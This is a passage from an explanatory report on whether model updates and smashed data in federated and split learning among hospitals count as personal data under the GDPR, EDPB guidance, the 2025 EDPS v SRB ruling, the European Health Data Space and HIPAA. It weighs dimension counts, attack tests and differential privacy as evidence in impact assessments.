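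Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, with or without a name, so that someone could treat them differently. For data to be anonymous, the chance of this must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. A method of identification does not count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law.

Several details of the guidelines matter for a hospital consortium:

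- A contract is not a legal prohibition. An agreement that forbids hospitals to give the server the client's weights can support technical protection but can't replace it.
- Lack of skill is a weak defence. If the server's operator cannot run a reconstruction attack but could easily hire someone who can, the attack still counts.
- Lack of motive is also a weak defence, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
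- A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. An average that hides 5,256 patients and exposes one is not anonymous.

Because of the last point, a hospital needs attack results for its most exposed patients as well as an average.

The guidelines also treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a record, link it to other data or infer information about an individual from it. Data that fail one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but they need further analysis.

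### The 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB*. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names, without having told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive them.

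According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. Pseudonymisation may prevent everyone except the original holder from identifying the people concerned. But the court ruled that the duty to inform people about recipients depends on the original holder's point of view when it collects the data. In this case, an agency had passed pseudonymised data to Deloitte. The agency could identify the people concerned, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

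By the same reasoning, a hospital that sends out smashed data has to tell its patients who the recipient will be, even if that recipient cannot identify anyone. The hospital can use its records to match each list of numbers to a patient.

Whether the data are personal for the server depends partly on who controls the server. Under the EDPB guidelines, data that are personal for a hospital are also personal for a company that processes them on the hospital's behalf. A cloud provider hired to run the server therefore can't call smashed data anonymous, however few values it receives for each patient. But a research institute that decides for itself how to use the data would be judged by its own ability to identify patients.

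Oddly, the cloud provider must follow instructions and has legal duties as a processor, while the institute, which can do more with the same numbers, may fall outside the GDPR. Under the guidelines, however, the data are also personal for the institute if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the patients.

An organisation that helps decide why and how data is processed can be a joint controller, and so legally responsible, even if it has no access to the data. A university that designs the model but leaves others to run the server could be in this position.

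### Applying the test to each kind of message

A model update is aggregate data, which can still be personal. The EDPB guidelines state that aggregate data may relate to an individual if some technique can extract information about that person. The EDPS briefing warns against assuming that updates are anonymous and calls for case-by-case assessment, starting when the system is designed. It also notes that reconstructing training data is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data.

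An update sent after each Vanderbilt patient would almost certainly be personal data, since the server could recover the record by division. If the hospital sent an update only after a full pass over its records, whether it was personal data would depend on the most exposed patient, such as the only one with a given diagnosis code. Secure aggregation changes who can read the update, so the legal question becomes how likely the other hospitals are to help the server remove the masks.

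Smashed data are harder than updates to present as anonymous. Each message concerns a single patient, so it appears to fail the criterion on isolating records. The EDPB also says that record-level data with many dimensions and high resolution are generally easier to re-identify. An independent server operator might still show that it could not link the data to anyone, but it would have to account for attacks that work without the client's weights and for the chance that a hospital would supply those weights.

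If smashed data are personal, they are probably also health data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. The court has ruled that when someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the rules for sensitive data apply to the whole set. A network layer mixes all its inputs, so a hospital would struggle to argue that only some of the 64 numbers are sensitive.

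Under the EDPB opinion, a finished model can be considered anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data directly from it and the chance of obtaining them through queries are both insignificant. Regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. In federated learning, every participating hospital has all the weights, so the tests should cover attackers who can inspect the model directly.

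Whether a model is anonymous affects hospitals that join later. If it is not, a hospital that uses it is processing the original patients' data and should check that the developers trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous and using it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its use, even if the training was unlawful.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have made it much easier for the operator of an independent server to treat smashed data as anonymous.

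Member states rejected the change in the position they agreed in October 2026, which keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The EDPB and the EDPS had also objected, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing definition and the 2025 ruling apply for now.

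### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, sets rules for researchers who want to use health records that others hold. Most of its rules on research access apply from March 2029. A researcher applies to a national health data access body, which may provide only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The body must provide anonymised data if that is enough. If the researcher shows that it isn't, the body can provide pseudonymised data, but the researcher doesn't get the key.

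Researchers work on the records inside a secure processing environment, a computer system that restricts and logs access, and may download only non-personal data. As in federated learning, the analysis goes to the data, but there is also a check on what leaves. A team training one model across two countries' environments would probably have to show that each update was non-personal before sending it out. Smashed data would need the same check for every patient on every pass, so split learning across environments looks impractical.

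The regulation also forbids researchers to re-identify patients. Because this ban is law, it carries more weight in the anonymity test than a consortium's contract. The EDPB still allows for evidence that people would ignore the ban, for example because nobody enforces it.

### The American rules

HIPAA separates the two questions in a similar way. The minimum necessary rule applies to identifiable patient information, even when used within the hospital, but not to information the hospital has de-identified. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, because it determines whether regulation applies.

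A hospital can de-identify data in two ways. Under the Safe Harbor method, it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and all parts of dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person concludes and documents that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is "very small".

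Safe Harbor works best if the hospital removes the identifiers before training. The smashed data then come only from de-identified records and, by the data processing inequality, can't reveal more than those records do. The hospital can't, in any clear sense, remove identifiers from the smashed data alone, since a layer may have mixed a date of birth into all 64 numbers. Even if the hospital removes the identifiers before training, the smashed data may not meet Safe Harbor, because its 18 kinds of identifier include any other unique identifying characteristic, and a list of 64 precise numbers may well be unique to one patient.

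The same message could therefore be de-identified in Tennessee and personal data in Germany. Safe Harbor depends mostly on whether the data contains particular kinds of information, while the European test depends on everything that someone might reasonably do with the data. Expert Determination is closer to the European test because both depend on the recipient and on what other information is available.

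### What counts as evidence

The EDPB opinion refers to attack tests, differential privacy and a figure similar to the dimension count, but treats none of them as conclusive. Under the opinion, developers should ideally document the ratio of the amount of training data to the number of parameters, with an analysis of its effect on the model. This ratio is the inverse of Li and colleagues' $N/n$. With all 26,283 Vanderbilt records and 186,049 parameters, it is about one record for every seven parameters.

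The EDPB uses the ratio to help judge whether a finished model can resist re-identification. It sets no threshold for the ratio and doesn't use it to compare federated with split learning. The number of values in a smashed record, $d$, is not on the list, although the anonymisation guidelines treat high dimensionality as one of several risk factors.

The opinion accepts passing an attack test as evidence of resistance, but only to the attacks tested. Regulators should consider how many tests the developers ran, how often and how well. The opinion names differential privacy as an example of an effective technique but gives no acceptable epsilon. American guidance likewise sets no number for a "very small" risk.

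The GDPR requires an impact assessment for large-scale processing of health data. The assessment must cover necessity and proportionality, the risks to patients, and the measures that reduce those risks. Each kind of evidence fits best in a different part of the assessment.

| Evidence | Where it helps in an impact assessment | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension count | Necessity and proportionality | The hospital compared designs and did not send more values than the task needed | That the values are anonymous |
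| Attack test | Risks to patients | How often specific attacks succeed against this system, including for rare cases | That a better attack would fail |
| Epsilon and delta | Measures to reduce risk | A limit on what any attacker can learn from one patient's participation | That the remaining risk is legally insignificant |

An epsilon of 1 for each patient, covering every message, would strongly support a claim of anonymity, although a regulator could still disagree. With an epsilon of 8, the hospital would also need attack tests, because the limit on membership inference is weak.

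The EDPB says a regulator may find that developers failed in their duty to demonstrate compliance if it cannot confirm from their documents that they took effective steps to anonymise a model. This can happen even if nobody has extracted a patient's data. An assessment of anonymity also goes out of date as attacks improve, and data that were once anonymous can become personal again. The EDPB therefore recommends repeating the assessment periodically, which a consortium can do only if it has recorded what it shared and with whom.
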